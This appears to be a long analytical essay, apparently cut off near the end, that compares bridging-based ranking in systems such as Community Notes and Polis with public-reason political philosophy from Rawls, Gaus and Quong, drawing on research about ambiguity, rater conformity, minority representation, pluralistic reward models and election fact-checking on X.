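Suppose the town settles on a way to divide its people, and a rule then passes with strong support in every camp. A resident who voted against it must still obey it, and she may ask what gives her neighbours the right to make her. One answer, based on bridging, is that people in every camp wanted the rule. Many political philosophers would call this the wrong kind of answer, because they care about whether she could accept the reasons for the rule.

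### Justifying rules to the people they bind

Public reason is the view that shared rules must be justifiable to everyone they are meant to bind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* places this standard, that each person could reasonably accept a rule, between two simpler ones, that people have consented to the rule and that the rule is correct. Supporters of public reason hold that nobody is naturally subject to anyone else's authority, and that free people will go on disagreeing about religion and the good life even when they all reason carefully. A ruler who imposed the true faith would therefore still be ruling many people on grounds they could not accept.

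Taken literally, this test would let murderers block the law against murder. Nearly all its supporters therefore idealise the people to whom rules must be justifiable, imagining them as better informed or fairer than they are.

The most influential version is John Rawls's, which concerns reasonable citizens. *Political Liberalism* (2005) describes them as people who see one another as free and equal, offer fair terms of cooperation, and keep to those terms even against their own interests, provided that others do too. They must also think it at least reasonable for others to accept the terms as equals, and not because of domination, manipulation or a weak social position. Rawls calls this the criterion of reciprocity. He notes that Servetus, the theologian burned for heresy in Geneva in 1553, could understand well why Calvin wanted to burn him, but under this criterion Calvin needed a reason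 that Servetus could also accept as a free and equal citizen. Rawls thinks there is no such reason for denying people religious liberty or for denying women the vote.

"Reasonable" is a moral term here, so someone can be clever and consistent without being reasonable. In *Justice as Fairness* (2001), Rawls says people who use a stronger bargaining position to impose lesser basic rights on others are unreasonable, though they may be perfectly rational.

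### Consensus or truce

In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus from a modus vivendi, in which opponents support the same rules the way hostile states keep a treaty, only because breaking it doesn't pay. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both believed that rulers should uphold the true religion and repress heresy, so toleration between them would last only while neither side could win.

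In an overlapping consensus, each side has its own moral reasons for supporting the rules. Rawls imagines a believer whose faith teaches toleration, a follower of Kant or Mill, and a third person who values free institutions without basing that on any wider doctrine. All three would keep supporting the rules even if their own view became dominant, which is how Rawls distinguishes a consensus from a truce.

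A bridging score doesn't measure whether people support a rule on principle or because they fear the other side. Suppose 90% of each camp in a town approves a rule that nobody may shut down the other side's newspaper. The rule's minimum score is 0.9 whether people believe in a free press or would gladly close the rival paper but fear for their own. Now suppose a new housing estate doubles the size of camp B. If people believe in a free press, approval stays the same. If they were only protecting their own paper, most of camp B now expects to win a fight over the newspapers, its approval drops to 20%, and the rule fails. The earlier ratings couldn't be used to predict this because they recorded only what people approved at the time. A designer could ask raters whether they would still approve if their own side were in charge. Some would overstate their commitment to the rule, but a large drop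 in approval would be informative.

Rawls thought truces had some value. He suggests in *Justice as Fairness* that people may first accept liberal rules reluctantly, then come to value what the rules achieve, and finally adjust their religious or moral views where these conflict with the rules. Most people's views are loose enough to allow this. He also assumes that people tend to trust others more when they see them deliberately doing their part in fair arrangements. Bridging might start the same process if each camp could see the other approve fair rules and then follow them. A ranked feed probably wouldn't be enough, since users see the highly ranked posts but not who approved them.

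### Political in the wrong way

Rawls also distinguished his idea from everyday consensus politics. He calls a conception of justice "political in the wrong way" if it is a workable compromise between existing interests or is tailored to the doctrines people already hold. His example is the list of primary goods, the rights and all-purpose means that citizens need whatever they want from life. He wants this list to be fair to citizens rather than to their doctrines. He derives it from the idea of society as a fair system of cooperation, rather than surveying a society's doctrines and choosing a list near their centre of gravity, which might seem the best way to win support. He hopes that people with different doctrines will endorse the list once it has been derived.

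Bridging is very close to the method Rawls rejected. Suppose 80% of each camp approves a legal protection for the minority, and then a rumour cuts approval in camp B to 30%. The protection's score falls from 0.8 to 0.3, though the minority is owed it as much as before. For Rawls, the rumour might make the protection harder to maintain, but it would not make it less just.

Rawls relies partly on existing opinion, because he takes his starting ideas from the public culture of democratic societies. He would have less to build on where few people had ever thought of one another as equals. But he doesn't revise the idea of equal citizenship whenever a faction gives it up, whereas a bridging score can change with every new vote.

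### Whose objections count

The two approaches differ most clearly over guaranteeing the minority the vote. Bridging starts with the actual approvals of everyone in the rater pool. Most of camp B, the intolerant camp, rejects the guarantee, and that is enough to veto it. Rawls would ask what reason these opponents could give the ten people who would lose the vote. They may have many reasons, such as that the ten are wrong about God, but none that the ten could accept as equal citizens. For Rawls, their opposition therefore has no weight, and the guarantee stands.

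In another way, Rawls is more demanding than bridging. Public reason requires a justification for each person, while a bridging score depends only on each camp's approval rate. A rule with 85% approval in both camps scores very well, but under public reason its supporters must still justify it to the other 15%. Supporters of the dress ban would have to justify it to the people who wear the clothes. Disliking headscarves would not be an acceptable reason, but wanting a visibly neutral civil service might be. So reasonable citizens could perhaps disagree about the ban, although Rawls thinks that denying a basic liberty normally violates reciprocity. Still, if officials and citizens all argue from public reasons, he accepts the majority's decision as legitimate law, even for people who think another law more reasonable.

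Approval can also come from fear. Imagine a rule that allows the minority to worship only in private houses. Both camps like it, and all ten members of the minority approve because they fear the town will otherwise expel them. The rule scores close to 1, and giving the minority its own camp would not lower the score. By the criterion of reciprocity, approval from such a weak position doesn't justify the rule.

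### Losing a veto without losing rights

Political liberals argue that ignoring the objections of 40 people does not make them second-class citizens, because a citizen's rights never included a veto over other people's equality.

Jonathan Quong, a political philosopher who has written extensively about unreasonable citizens, thinks those rights have clear limits. In an interview, 3:16's *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*, he denies that neo-Nazis have a protected right to march through the streets claiming that other citizens lack equal standing. He compares this to stealing people's property on the grounds that their interests don't matter. The comparison also suggests that unreasonable people keep their other rights, just as a thief keeps the right to a fair trial and to practise his religion. Likewise, the 40 opponents would lose their power to block the minority's vote but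 keep their own votes, freedom of worship and police protection. This is much gentler than dropping camp B from the rater pool, which would also silence its members on the subject of the roads.

Quong's example goes beyond removing a veto, because a march also loses protection. A state that may ban such marches doesn't have to, but if it does, somebody must decide which marches qualify. Steiner argues against Quong in *Unreasonableness and Rights* that such conduct can justifiably be prohibited because it violates other people's just rights, not because it is unreasonable. An offensive march that violated nobody's rights would then presumably remain protected. I expect many liberals would be more comfortable with this view, though it requires a theory of which rights people have.

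Rawls would generally tolerate these people as long as they don't threaten stability, and hopes that they will gradually come to support liberal institutions. In *The place of unreasonable people beyond Rawls*, Sala (2013) goes further and proposes including some of them in public debate through a stable modus vivendi. Bridging might suit this purpose because people can approve particular rules without first accepting everyone's equality.

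### Accepting a rule for different reasons

Gerald Gaus, another leading theorist of public reason, seems closer to bridging. Most theorists think citizens should justify rules by reasons they share, but on Gaus's convergence view, they can accept a rule for entirely different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* compares this to trading apples for bananas, where each person wants what the other has. Similarly, a believer might support religious freedom because her scripture forbids forced conversion, and an atheist because he fears the clergy. The encyclopedia's general principle is that the state may coerce people by law only when every one of them has a good enough reason to support that law, and convergence theorists let those reasons differ.

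A bridging score also doesn't restrict people's reasons, but it counts their objections as they stand. Gaus instead considers what people would be justified in believing after a "respectable amount" of good reasoning from their own commitments. He points out that real people may refuse their assent out of "obstinacy, selfishness, laziness, perversity, or confusion". Suppose a man in camp B opposes the minority's vote only because he has heard that its members take orders from a foreign government. Gaus would disregard his objection if a little checking would dispel the rumour, while a bridging score would count it like any other.

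Gaus also presumes, as many liberals do, that people should be free unless someone can justify coercing them. Bridging has no such presumption and scores the dress ban and its alternative in the same way. The ban has a minimum score of 0.64. If everyone who rejects the ban approves of leaving the minority's dress alone, that alternative scores only 0.16, because just seven of the 45 people in camp B reject the ban. Under Gaus's presumption, only the ban needs a justification, because forbidding clothes is coercive and allowing them isn't. The ban fails if even one wearer lacks sufficient reason to accept it. The presumption is less useful for the vote, which gives people a share of power over others as well as protecting them.

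Gaus's mild idealisation has a drawback. In a passage quoted by the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, Quong warns that too little idealisation may leave public reason unable to justify even rules against racial or sexual discrimination, because a committed racist might reason respectably from his own values and still object. *Justification, coercion, and the place of public reason* (Van Schoelandt, 2014) examines a related objection based on Quong's example of Carl, whose religious fascism gives him grounds for believing that he must kill infidels. If the state may coerce people only for reasons accessible to all of them, it seems unable to justify stopping Carl.

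Heavier idealisation would solve this, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the more a theorist corrects a person's beliefs and values, the less reason the real person has to care what the corrected version would accept. Bridging avoids the problem of a single objector like Carl, because one person barely changes a camp's approval rate. But if most of a camp agreed with him, that camp could block a rule against killing infidels.

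### The case for actual agreement

Idealisation makes public reason safer for minorities but harder for everyone else to check. If a company announces that every reasonable user could accept its rule, a user who rejects the rule learns only that the company considers him unreasonable. If the company instead publishes the votes and 58% of his own camp approved, he can see that people who usually agree with him consented, and no official had to certify anybody as reasonable.

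Rawls wanted an account of legitimacy, and he was aware that it could become a way for people in power to satisfy themselves that they are acting properly. A philosopher who applies his test can publish the argument and wait for objections, but a company that applied it to hundreds of proposals would mostly be reassuring itself that it was acting properly.

Habermas holds that justifying a norm requires a real discussion in which the people it affects can challenge one another's claims. Bridging partly meets this demand because real people decide, but they can usually do so with a click, without listening to anyone the rule would harm.

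The approval of a losing user's camp also gives him only limited reassurance. He may not think of the camp as his side if an algorithm inferred it from his ratings, and 42% of its members didn't approve the rule either. Actual approval is fairly good evidence that people will tolerate a rule, but much weaker evidence that the rule treats them fairly, especially if it burdens only a few of them.

### Does consensus suppress useful conflict?

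Some critics think that even sincere agreement can be the wrong goal. Clyde contrasts bridging algorithms with mini-publics, short meetings much like the citizens' assemblies that Ovadya favours. Mini-publics often reduce polarization, but Clyde thinks they are distinctive because participants leave with opinions they can endorse on reflection. In his view, people who only see what an algorithm promotes miss that experience. He also fears that pushing a system hard enough towards agreement would mean treating pluralism as a problem to remove.

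Rawls shares part of this worry. He insists that there must always be several permissible forms of public reason and that new ones must be able to emerge, because otherwise society might repress the claims of groups that arise from social change.

Defenders of bridging can reply that it aims to improve conflict rather than reduce it. Ovadya wanted ranking to reward positive interactions across divides, even on divisive topics. A post might argue one side's case so well that opponents find it worth reading without changing their minds. The strength of this reply depends largely on what raters are asked. A fierce argument can score well if they are asked whether it helped them understand the other side, but probably not if they are asked whether they agree with it. The reply is therefore more convincing for a social media feed than for a vote on chatbot rules, where people approve or reject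 the rule itself.

Rawls might have doubts about testing for agreement across camps, even in feeds. He applies public reason only to constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, and mainly to judges, officials and candidates. He explicitly exempts the media and the rest of civil society, where he wants full and open discussion. A feed that demotes whatever one camp dislikes applies a test of agreement to that discussion.

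But a platform can't avoid influencing the discussion. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that platforms already govern public communication, because they shape how people communicate and who gets attention. He thinks such power needs the right ends, the right procedures and proper authority. Promoting understanding through a bridging score may be a defensible end, and a better one than keeping people scrolling, but that doesn't give the company authority to choose it for everyone.

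### Agreement on vague words

Both camps may also approve a rule because each interprets it differently. For example, both might approve a rule that the chatbot should be fair to every religion, while half the voters think fairness lets the chatbot turn away the minority's planning application. The camps would then agree on the rule's wording but little else. Rawls thought that agreeing on principles without agreeing on how to apply them was "not an effective agreement at all".

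Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, devised a way to measure this. They give raters a rule and a concrete case, and ask whether the rule permits the case and, separately, whether it prohibits it. Combining the two answers gives each rater a score from 0, for a clear prohibition, to 1, for clear permission. If x is the average across raters, their disagreement about the case is

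d = 4x(1 − x)

A rule's ambiguity is the average of d over all the cases. If raters split evenly over whether the fairness rule permits the chatbot to refuse the application, d is 1. If 90% say it doesn't and 10% say it does, d is 0.36, and if they all agree, d is 0. d is also 1 when every rater is undecided, since a rule that nobody can interpret is as ambiguous as one that raters interpret in opposite ways.

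The researchers expected vaguer proposals to win wider support by postponing disagreements. They tested this on four Polis consultations, one about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. Each proposal's bridging score was the lower of its approval rates in the two camps. They found no significant link between ambiguity and bridging in any of the four consultations.

Dong and colleagues also examined statements from the Habermas Machine experiments, using only groups that began with at least one supporter and one opponent. As statements became vaguer, fewer people strongly agreed and more slightly agreed or were neutral, while the share who disagreed changed only modestly. Vagueness seems to have weakened support without winning over opponents. One explanation they offer is that vague statements don't reassure either side about what a proposal would do in practice.

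This evidence is encouraging for bridging but not conclusive. Language models generated the cases and acted as the raters in these tests. On 20 university speech policies, the resulting ambiguity scores correlated at only 0.48 with human raters' scores, and the researchers didn't make this comparison for the Polis or Habermas data. They also didn't control for the length or extremism of the statements, which could have hidden an effect.

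Vague wording matters especially when people vote on principles for an AI system, because the system must apply them to cases voters never considered. Dong and colleagues cite research in which different interpreters of the same AI constitution agreed only 73% of the time. A company could reduce the problem by attaching a few sample decisions to each proposed rule, such as whether the chatbot must help with the minority's application. People would then approve the rule and the decisions together. Some rules would lose support, but the company would learn which ones had passed only because the camps read them differently.

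## Who and what does a bridging score leave out?

Even if both camps approve a rule and understand it the same way, its score reflects only part of what people think. Community Notes mainly sorts raters along a single line of disagreement, counts only people who submit ratings, and doesn't measure how much they care about the matter. Some raters may also hide their real opinion, because the system gives more influence to people who agree with its verdicts.

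### Disagreements that don't fit on one line

Suppose a post blames the town's religious minority for a measles outbreak, and a note answers it with figures from the health authority. Half the raters on the left and half on the right trust the authority and rate the note helpful. Everyone else rejects it. With the baseline μ at 0.2, as before, the note intercept is 0.3 and the note stays hidden. A mediocre note that a random half of each side liked would get the same score, because a model with one line of disagreement can't represent that the measles note divides people by how far they trust institutions.

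Andreou and Sirivianos found evidence of such a divide in their refit of the Community Notes model. In a separate test on a smaller set of ratings, adding a second line of disagreement cut the model's prediction error by 6% on ratings not used to fit it, while a third cut it by only 0.3%. They interpret the second line as trust in institutions because notes about COVID and Ukraine lie furthest out on it. Notes about immigration, which divide left and right the most, lie close to its centre.

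To check whether the second line only reflected the notes' topics, the researchers estimated raters' positions without any notes on COVID or Ukraine, then used those positions to predict ratings of notes on those two subjects. Positions on the second line improved these predictions more than positions on the first. So the second line seems to reflect a general difference in viewpoint, but nobody measured raters' trust in anything, and the researchers say part of the difference may be regional or linguistic.

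To see how this affects publication, they took the 20% of notes that divided left and right least, kept those with at least 100 ratings, and sorted them by distance from the centre of the second line. X published 71.5% of the notes nearest the centre and 11.7% of those furthest from it.

Andreou and Sirivianos caution that some of these notes may simply be less helpful, so the evidence doesn't prove that X is hiding good notes. The notes also had lower intercepts in the two-line model, so adding a line without changing the publication rule would not get them published. It would show that their support comes mostly from one end of the second line, which the current model incorrectly scores as generally weak appeal.

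X would then have to decide whether a note needs agreement across both divides or just one. Requiring both would hide more notes than the present rule does, while accepting either would publish more, perhaps including hostile notes that distrustful people on the left and right both like. A second line would also require more data, because each note would need raters in four corners rather than at two ends. X's code keeps a single factor "to avoid overfitting", which means mistaking chance patterns in the data for real ones, and X expects to add more factors as the data grow.

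### Small groups and missing raters

Many notes have too few raters to be scored along even one line of disagreement. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes*, counted 671,358 notes in 79 languages from September 2024 to June 2025, of which 413,950 were in English. India is among the ten countries that post most on X, but its languages had fewer than 700 notes between them. Of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes, 42 had no published notes.

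The rule might be unfair to these languages, or their notes might have too few ratings. Andreou and Sirivianos tried to distinguish these explanations by calculating what share of each language's notes X would publish if those notes had the same mix of rating counts as notes in general.

| Language | Notes | Median ratings per note | Published | Published, adjusted for ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
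| All | 2,334,630 | 37 | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| Arabic | 12,652 | 18 | 12.2% | 18.4% |
| Hindi | 2,540 | 31 | 8.4% | 9.3% |
| Greek | 1,921 | 19 | 7.8% | 11.7% |
| Korean | 916 | 15 | 14.2% | 22.8% |

After the adjustment, Greek is no longer behind, and Hindi is the only one of the ten languages studied that stays below the overall rate. So most of the shortfall seems to come from a lack of raters. The adjustment isn't perfect, because publication itself brings a note more ratings, and Greek notes with fewer than 100 ratings did worse than other notes with equally few. The languages were also identified only roughly, by script and accents.

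If the problem is a lack of raters, platforms could recruit more of them or translate notes so that people who speak other languages can help. Lowering the threshold for small communities would be riskier, since a few coordinated accounts could control what gets published. X already uses separate models to help notes in smaller communities get published, but Stewart and colleagues found that these models seem to stop helping in languages with fewer than about 100 notes. Keeping volunteers is also difficult. ISD-US's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) says that many notes get few or no ratings and that contributors rarely see any effect from their work.

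Notes about a religious minority that speaks the majority's language may, by contrast, attract hundreds of ratings, nearly all from people outside the minority. The minority's own ratings will be too few to shape the line, so the model may treat its objections as random error.

The make-up of the pool also affects what the algorithm treats as neutral. The note intercept reflects how a rater at zero on the line would judge the note, so it depends on where zero is. Gamba, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?*, show that the ratings alone can't determine where zero is. If all the raters' positions shift by the same amount, the intercepts can change to compensate, and every predicted rating stays the same. The penalties in the formula determine the position of zero by pulling it towards the average rater.

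The earlier examples put zero halfway between the camps, which gave the rule against helping the minority an intercept of 0.33 and the rule on describing religions accurately an intercept of 0.38. But the first camp has 600 of the 1,000 voters. If zero moved all the way to the average voter, the intercept would be overall approval minus the baseline. For the rule against helping the minority, that is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40, which would beat the other rule and reach the threshold.

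Gamba and colleagues prove that zero moves only part of the way to the average voter, by an amount that depends on the penalties. But suppose another 1,000 people join the first camp and vote as its present members do. If zero moves just half the way, the hostile rule's intercept is 0.44, even though nobody has changed their mind and approval in each camp is the same as before.

The proof assumes that ratings follow the model exactly and leaves out X's additional checks, so the effect on real notes may be smaller. Still, the proof weakens the claim that a large camp can't get its way by numbers alone. A designer could correct the imbalance by weighting the camps equally, but would first have to decide where the neutral point between them lies.

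### How much people care

Neither Community Notes nor Polis records how much a rater has at stake. Suppose the town votes on new benches and on an interpreter for the clinic. About 90% of each camp likes the benches, though hardly anyone would miss them. About 55% of each camp supports the interpreter, including all ten members of the minority. Some of them can't describe their symptoms without one. The benches have a minimum score of about 0.9 and the interpreter about 0.55.

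A sum of preferences like Harsanyi's could reverse this result. If each of the ten cares 20 times as much about the interpreter as anyone else does about either proposal, the interpreter gets 245 in favour and 45 against, compared with 90 and 10 for the benches.

Ignoring strength of feeling does have advantages, since a furious bigot counts for no more than a mild one and nobody gains by exaggerating. Giving each voter ten points to divide among the proposals could also discourage exaggeration. The minority could then put all its points on the interpreter, but supporters of the dress ban could put all of theirs on the ban.

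Bridging can also miss what most people care about. Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, imagine a site for fans of two rival basketball teams, the Celtics and the Knicks. If the only posts that both groups like are about Kadeem Allen, who played for both teams, bridging would fill the site with posts about him.

Something similar may happen to politics, since the subjects people feel strongly about are often the ones that divide them. In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues applied bridging to data on 70 million web links shared on Facebook. A simple version raised the quality of the sites at the top of the ranking but could push down links about controversial topics. They suggest that a platform ranking many topics together may need to account for topic. For example,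 it could compare a post about religious dress only with other posts on that subject. This would keep the subject in the feed, but someone would have to sort posts by topic and decide how much space each topic gets.

### Raters who learn to agree

In September 2022 Community Notes introduced Rating Impact, a score that rises when a contributor's rating matches a note's final verdict and falls when it doesn't. New contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes. A related measure, the Rater Helpfulness Score, also rewards ratings that match the final verdict, according to X's documentation on *contributor scores*. These rules help keep out vandals and careless raters, but they also give an honest dissenter a reason to rate notes the way everyone else does.

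In *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that this had happened by rerunning X's algorithm week by week on ratings from before and after 1 October 2022. They use "minority" to mean whichever side of the line has fewer raters, not an ethnic or religious group.

- The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained were closer to the centre on average.
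- Among 1,202 people who rated notes in both periods, the correlation between a rater's agreement with a note's viewpoint and the rating they gave it fell from 0.79 to 0.53.
- Minority raters gave a smaller share of their ratings to notes on controversial topics, a fall of 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

These results fit the idea that dissenters were conforming or avoiding contentious notes. But the study had no comparison group that was exempt from the new rule, and a lot else changed at the time. Notes became visible to everyone in the United States in October 2022, the standard for publishing them was relaxed, and Elon Musk bought the company. The results for the 1,202 continuing raters are more convincing than the rest because the arrival of newcomers can't directly explain them, but they don't isolate the effect of Rating Impact either.

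Alimohammadi and colleagues also model how conformity would distort the score. A rater reports a mixture of their own view and the verdict they expect:

report = ρ × own view + (1 − ρ) × expected verdict

where ρ is the weight they give their own view. Suppose a rater thinks a note deserves 0.2, expects a verdict of 0.9 and has a ρ of 0.6. Their report is 0.12 + 0.36 = 0.48, or roughly "somewhat helpful". If many dissenters do this, a note can appear to bridge a divide because people on one side have stopped saying what they think. The researchers prove that the algorithm recovers a note's true helpfulness when everyone is candid, but generally not when they conform.

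Their remedy is to weight raters by consistency instead of agreement. The algorithm first runs as usual, then measures how far each rater's ratings fall from the model's predictions. It then runs again, weighting each rater by one divided by that rater's average squared error. Someone whose ratings are typically off by 0.1 gets a weight of 100, while someone off by 0.2 gets 25. On real data, this cut the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by about 6% and the median error by 28%.

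Under this method, a rater can disagree with most verdicts and keep their influence as long as the model can predict the disagreement. That condition could exclude the people who most need protection. For example, a woman from the religious minority might vote like camp A on everything except notes about her religion. A model with one line of disagreement will predict her ratings of those notes badly, classify her as erratic and reduce her weight, while a partisan who always votes with his side will keep his. Adding more lines might help her, but only if enough people rate as she does. The study also doesn't establish whether the new weights would make raters more candid.

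### Representing groups in a selection

Bridging scores each item separately, so the top ten may all appeal to the same people. Revel and colleagues add a condition, called justified representation, on the selection as a whole. If a platform highlights k comments for n users, then in every group of at least n/k users who all approve some comment in common, at least one member must approve one of the highlighted comments. The platform picks the highest-scoring set that meets this condition, or an approximation of it. It doesn't need to know anyone's religion or politics, because the groups are defined by what people approve.

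They tested this on comments about campus protests from two Remesh sessions of about 300 people each, choosing eight comments for each of ten questions. When they ranked comments by the lowest approval rate among left, centre and right, 15% of participants approved none of the eight. Adding the condition reduced this to 4%. On average, the best selection without the condition had a total bridging score only 1.06 times as high as the selection with it.

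The loss in bridging score can be much greater in theory. With ten comments, the condition could reduce the total score to a tenth of what it would otherwise be. The loss is limited if opinions fall into a few groups, each with a comment that all its members like. With eight comments and three such groups, the total score without the condition can be at most 8/(8 − 3) = 1.6 times the score with it. The experiment reordered old comments and relied on predictions for most of the votes, so nobody yet knows how users would respond to a live version.

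The guarantee is also weak. If the invented town chose ten statements, n/k would be ten, so the religious minority would be just large enough to qualify. But nine of its members support repairing the roads, so once road repairs are on the list, the group counts as represented, even if the list omits its right to vote. Stronger versions of the condition guarantee more to larger groups, but ten people in 100 would still be entitled to only one statement.

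The condition also protects groups regardless of what they want. If ten people in camp B approved only of denying the minority the vote, the list would have to include that statement. A comment section can display this view beside its opposite, and readers may benefit from knowing that their neighbours hold it. But this remedy is of little use when a town has to make a single decision, because the town can't both deny and guarantee the same people the vote.

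### Keeping several reward models

An AI developer can preserve disagreement in a similar way. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace the usual single reward model with a small set of them. The aim is for the share of reward models that prefer one answer to another to match the share of people who do. They measure the error as the average of

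(share of models − share of people)²

over many pairs of answers. If 60% of raters want the chatbot to refuse the religious minority's planning application and 40% want it to help, a single reward model that always prefers refusal has an error of (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. Five equally weighted models, three favouring refusal and two favouring help, have an error of zero.

The developer trains the first reward model on the recorded split of opinion, then trains each further model on the remaining error. This doesn't require knowing who gave which rating or dividing people into camps, so it avoids the problem of groups too small to form a camp. On four datasets, two to four models were enough to match the split better than any single model that always picks a side could. The models also ranked answers differently from one another.

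Each reward model needs its own training run, and the full method also trains a separate language model on each one. The developer then has to decide how to use the resulting models. The chatbot could show several answers, let users choose a model, or pick one at random for each request. Showing several answers would suit a question about whether the town should ban religious dress, where a user may want to hear different views.

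A chatbot that picked among the five models at random would handle the planning application poorly, because it would turn the minority away three times in five. Halpern and colleagues provide a way to remove reward models that disagree with people unusually often, though this loses some accuracy. But the method selects models for removal by how unpopular their preferences are, so it would remove a rare prejudice and leave a common one. They accept that matching the population's opinions isn't always appropriate, and that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested issues. Here, though, the hostile majority wants the chatbot to refuse to help the minority with its application.

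## What happens when polarization is deep?

Bridging works only if some people in each camp will approve of things the other camp likes. In a deeply polarized society there may be few such people. Some people reject a proposal because of what it would do and others because their opponents want it, and both reactions lower its score.

In the rough model of Community Notes used earlier, a note reaches the 0.40 threshold if the two camps' approval rates add up to at least 120%. Suppose a note corrects a false story that camp B likes, and 90% of camp A rates it helpful. In a mildly divided town, half of camp B might accept the correction and rate it helpful too, so the total is 140% and the note appears. If distrust cuts camp B's approval to 15%, the total is 105% and the same note stays hidden. A note warning about fake concert tickets still gets 90% approval in both camps. As distrust grows,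 the notes that appear are increasingly about subjects the camps don't disagree on.

A ranked site would fill up with such items, much as the basketball fans' site would fill up with posts about Kadeem Allen. A visitor might conclude that the town had no conflict.

### Four elections on X

In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Science Advances, 2026), Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked for this pattern in all the notes X had released by March 2025, about 1.9 million notes with 135 million ratings.

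They first checked whether the model's line of disagreement matches real politics. In 13 countries, including Japan, Brazil, Israel, Poland and the United States, they took people whose posts had attracted notes and estimated their politics based on which members of parliament they followed. They then used each author's position on the country's main political divide to predict whether the polarity factor of a note on that author's post would be positive or negative. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the predictions averaged 0.81, ranging from 0.73 in Israel to 0.85 in Poland. In the United States, 95.0% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of zero, and 94.6% of notes on posts by Democratic members fell on the other. So the algorithm generally finds the divide it is supposed to bridge, and a low publication rate for political notes is what one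 would expect if it works as designed.

X showed 11.97% of the notes that called a post misleading. Raters agreed that another 2.81% were unhelpful and never reached a verdict on the remaining 85.22%. For four elections, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared election-related notes with all of the country's notes from a month before the vote to a week after it.

| Election | Election notes shown | All notes shown |
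|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

The table understates the gap, because the right-hand column includes the election notes. If 40% of the American notes in that period were about the election, for example, X must have shown about 20% of the rest. But the study found election notes by searching for very broad lists of keywords, and the British list includes "immigration", "economy" and "Scotland". The figures therefore describe political argument during an election season more than claims about voting.

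Further keyword searches of American notes gave publication rates of 39.0% for scams, 11.7% for the war in Ukraine, 6.0% for US politics and 5.5% for Israel and Palestine. The differences between accounts were even larger. About 33% of the annotated posts from one well-known conspiracy account carried a published note, compared with 2.6% for Elon Musk, who owns X, and 0.1% for Kamala Harris's campaign. The account figures exclude deleted posts, and people often delete a post once a note appears.

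Notes on some of the subjects that matter most to minorities were especially unlikely to be published. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sorted political posts by topic, posts about equality and posts about freedom and human rights were among the least likely to get a published note, while posts about crime, the military and the environment were more likely to get one. Words typical of the equality group include "trans", "racist" and "black". In India, the words "Muslim" and "Hindu" were less common in published notes than in unpublished ones. These counts don't separate notes that defended a group from notes that attacked it, so they can't show whether minorities gained or lost overall. But they suggest that bridging helps least on the subjects where illiberal preferences usually come up.

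Notes on uncontroversial subjects may also have an unearned advantage. Over three quarters of ratings concern political posts, so the model's line mainly measures political views. If a left-wing and a right-wing supporter of the same football club both like a note about a transfer, the model counts this as agreement between opponents. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest this may be one reason 18.5% of non-political posts with proposed notes had a note published, compared with 11.9% of political posts.

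### Were the election notes any good?

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did not measure the quality of the notes, and election notes may be worse than others. If election notes were half as likely as other notes to be accurate and relevant, this alone could produce a gap as large as the American one, even if nobody rated notes along partisan lines.

Some evidence supports this explanation. Poynter (2024), a journalism publication, described many notes on the American election as "banal bickering". Sources also seem to matter. Only 3.5% of proposed notes cited a professional fact-check, but X showed 21.3% of those, nearly twice the average. Raters may have been rewarding good evidence, or fact-checkers may already have picked the claims that evidence could settle.

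The same figures suggest that whether a note appears depends on more than its quality. Notes that cited fact-checks appeared 26.9% of the time when the writer was on the right of the model's line and 17.6% of the time when the writer was on the left. This may be because a right-leaning writer usually corrects a left-wing post, which pleases the right, while citing a kind of source the left tends to trust. A left-leaning writer who cites the same fact-checker may please only the left.

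de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025), in *The trust-consensus paradox*, judged quality directly. They work for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, and they read the 25 notes on the 2024 American elections that had the most ratings. They considered 11 of them accurate, necessary and consistent with X's standards, but X had published only two. By this count, more than half of the notes deserved to fail and most of the good ones failed as well. Twenty-five is a small sample, and the most heavily rated notes are probably also the most bitterly disputed.

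The 74% figure that Meta's Oversight Board cited comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. According to VOA, the group examined 283 misleading posts about the election and found that X did not show an accurate note on 209 of them, which together had 2.2 billion views. Poor quality can't explain why X didn't show these notes, unless the group was too generous in calling them accurate.

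So quality probably accounts for a good part of the gap, but many accurate notes also go unpublished. To measure the two effects separately, reviewers would have to grade election notes and other notes without knowing which ones X had published.

### Fifty-one corrections in Los Angeles

A rumour about the Los Angeles mayoral primary of 2 June 2026 is a useful test because the facts were unusually clear. Posts on X claimed that the conservative challenger, Spencer Pratt, had received none of 24,000 new votes. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) traces the claim to the timing of an automated results feed from the Associated Press. On the night of 3 June, the feed added about 24,000 votes for one group of candidates, including the incumbent, Karen Bass. One minute later it added the votes for a second group, including Pratt. Somebody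 took a screenshot between the two updates, and the posts soon followed. Over both updates, Pratt gained 21,870 votes and Bass 12,850.

The county's published results contradicted the claim. The US attorney in Los Angeles, who served in Donald Trump's own Justice Department, reviewed the official records and called it false. Musk still boosted accounts spreading it, and it eventually reached Trump.

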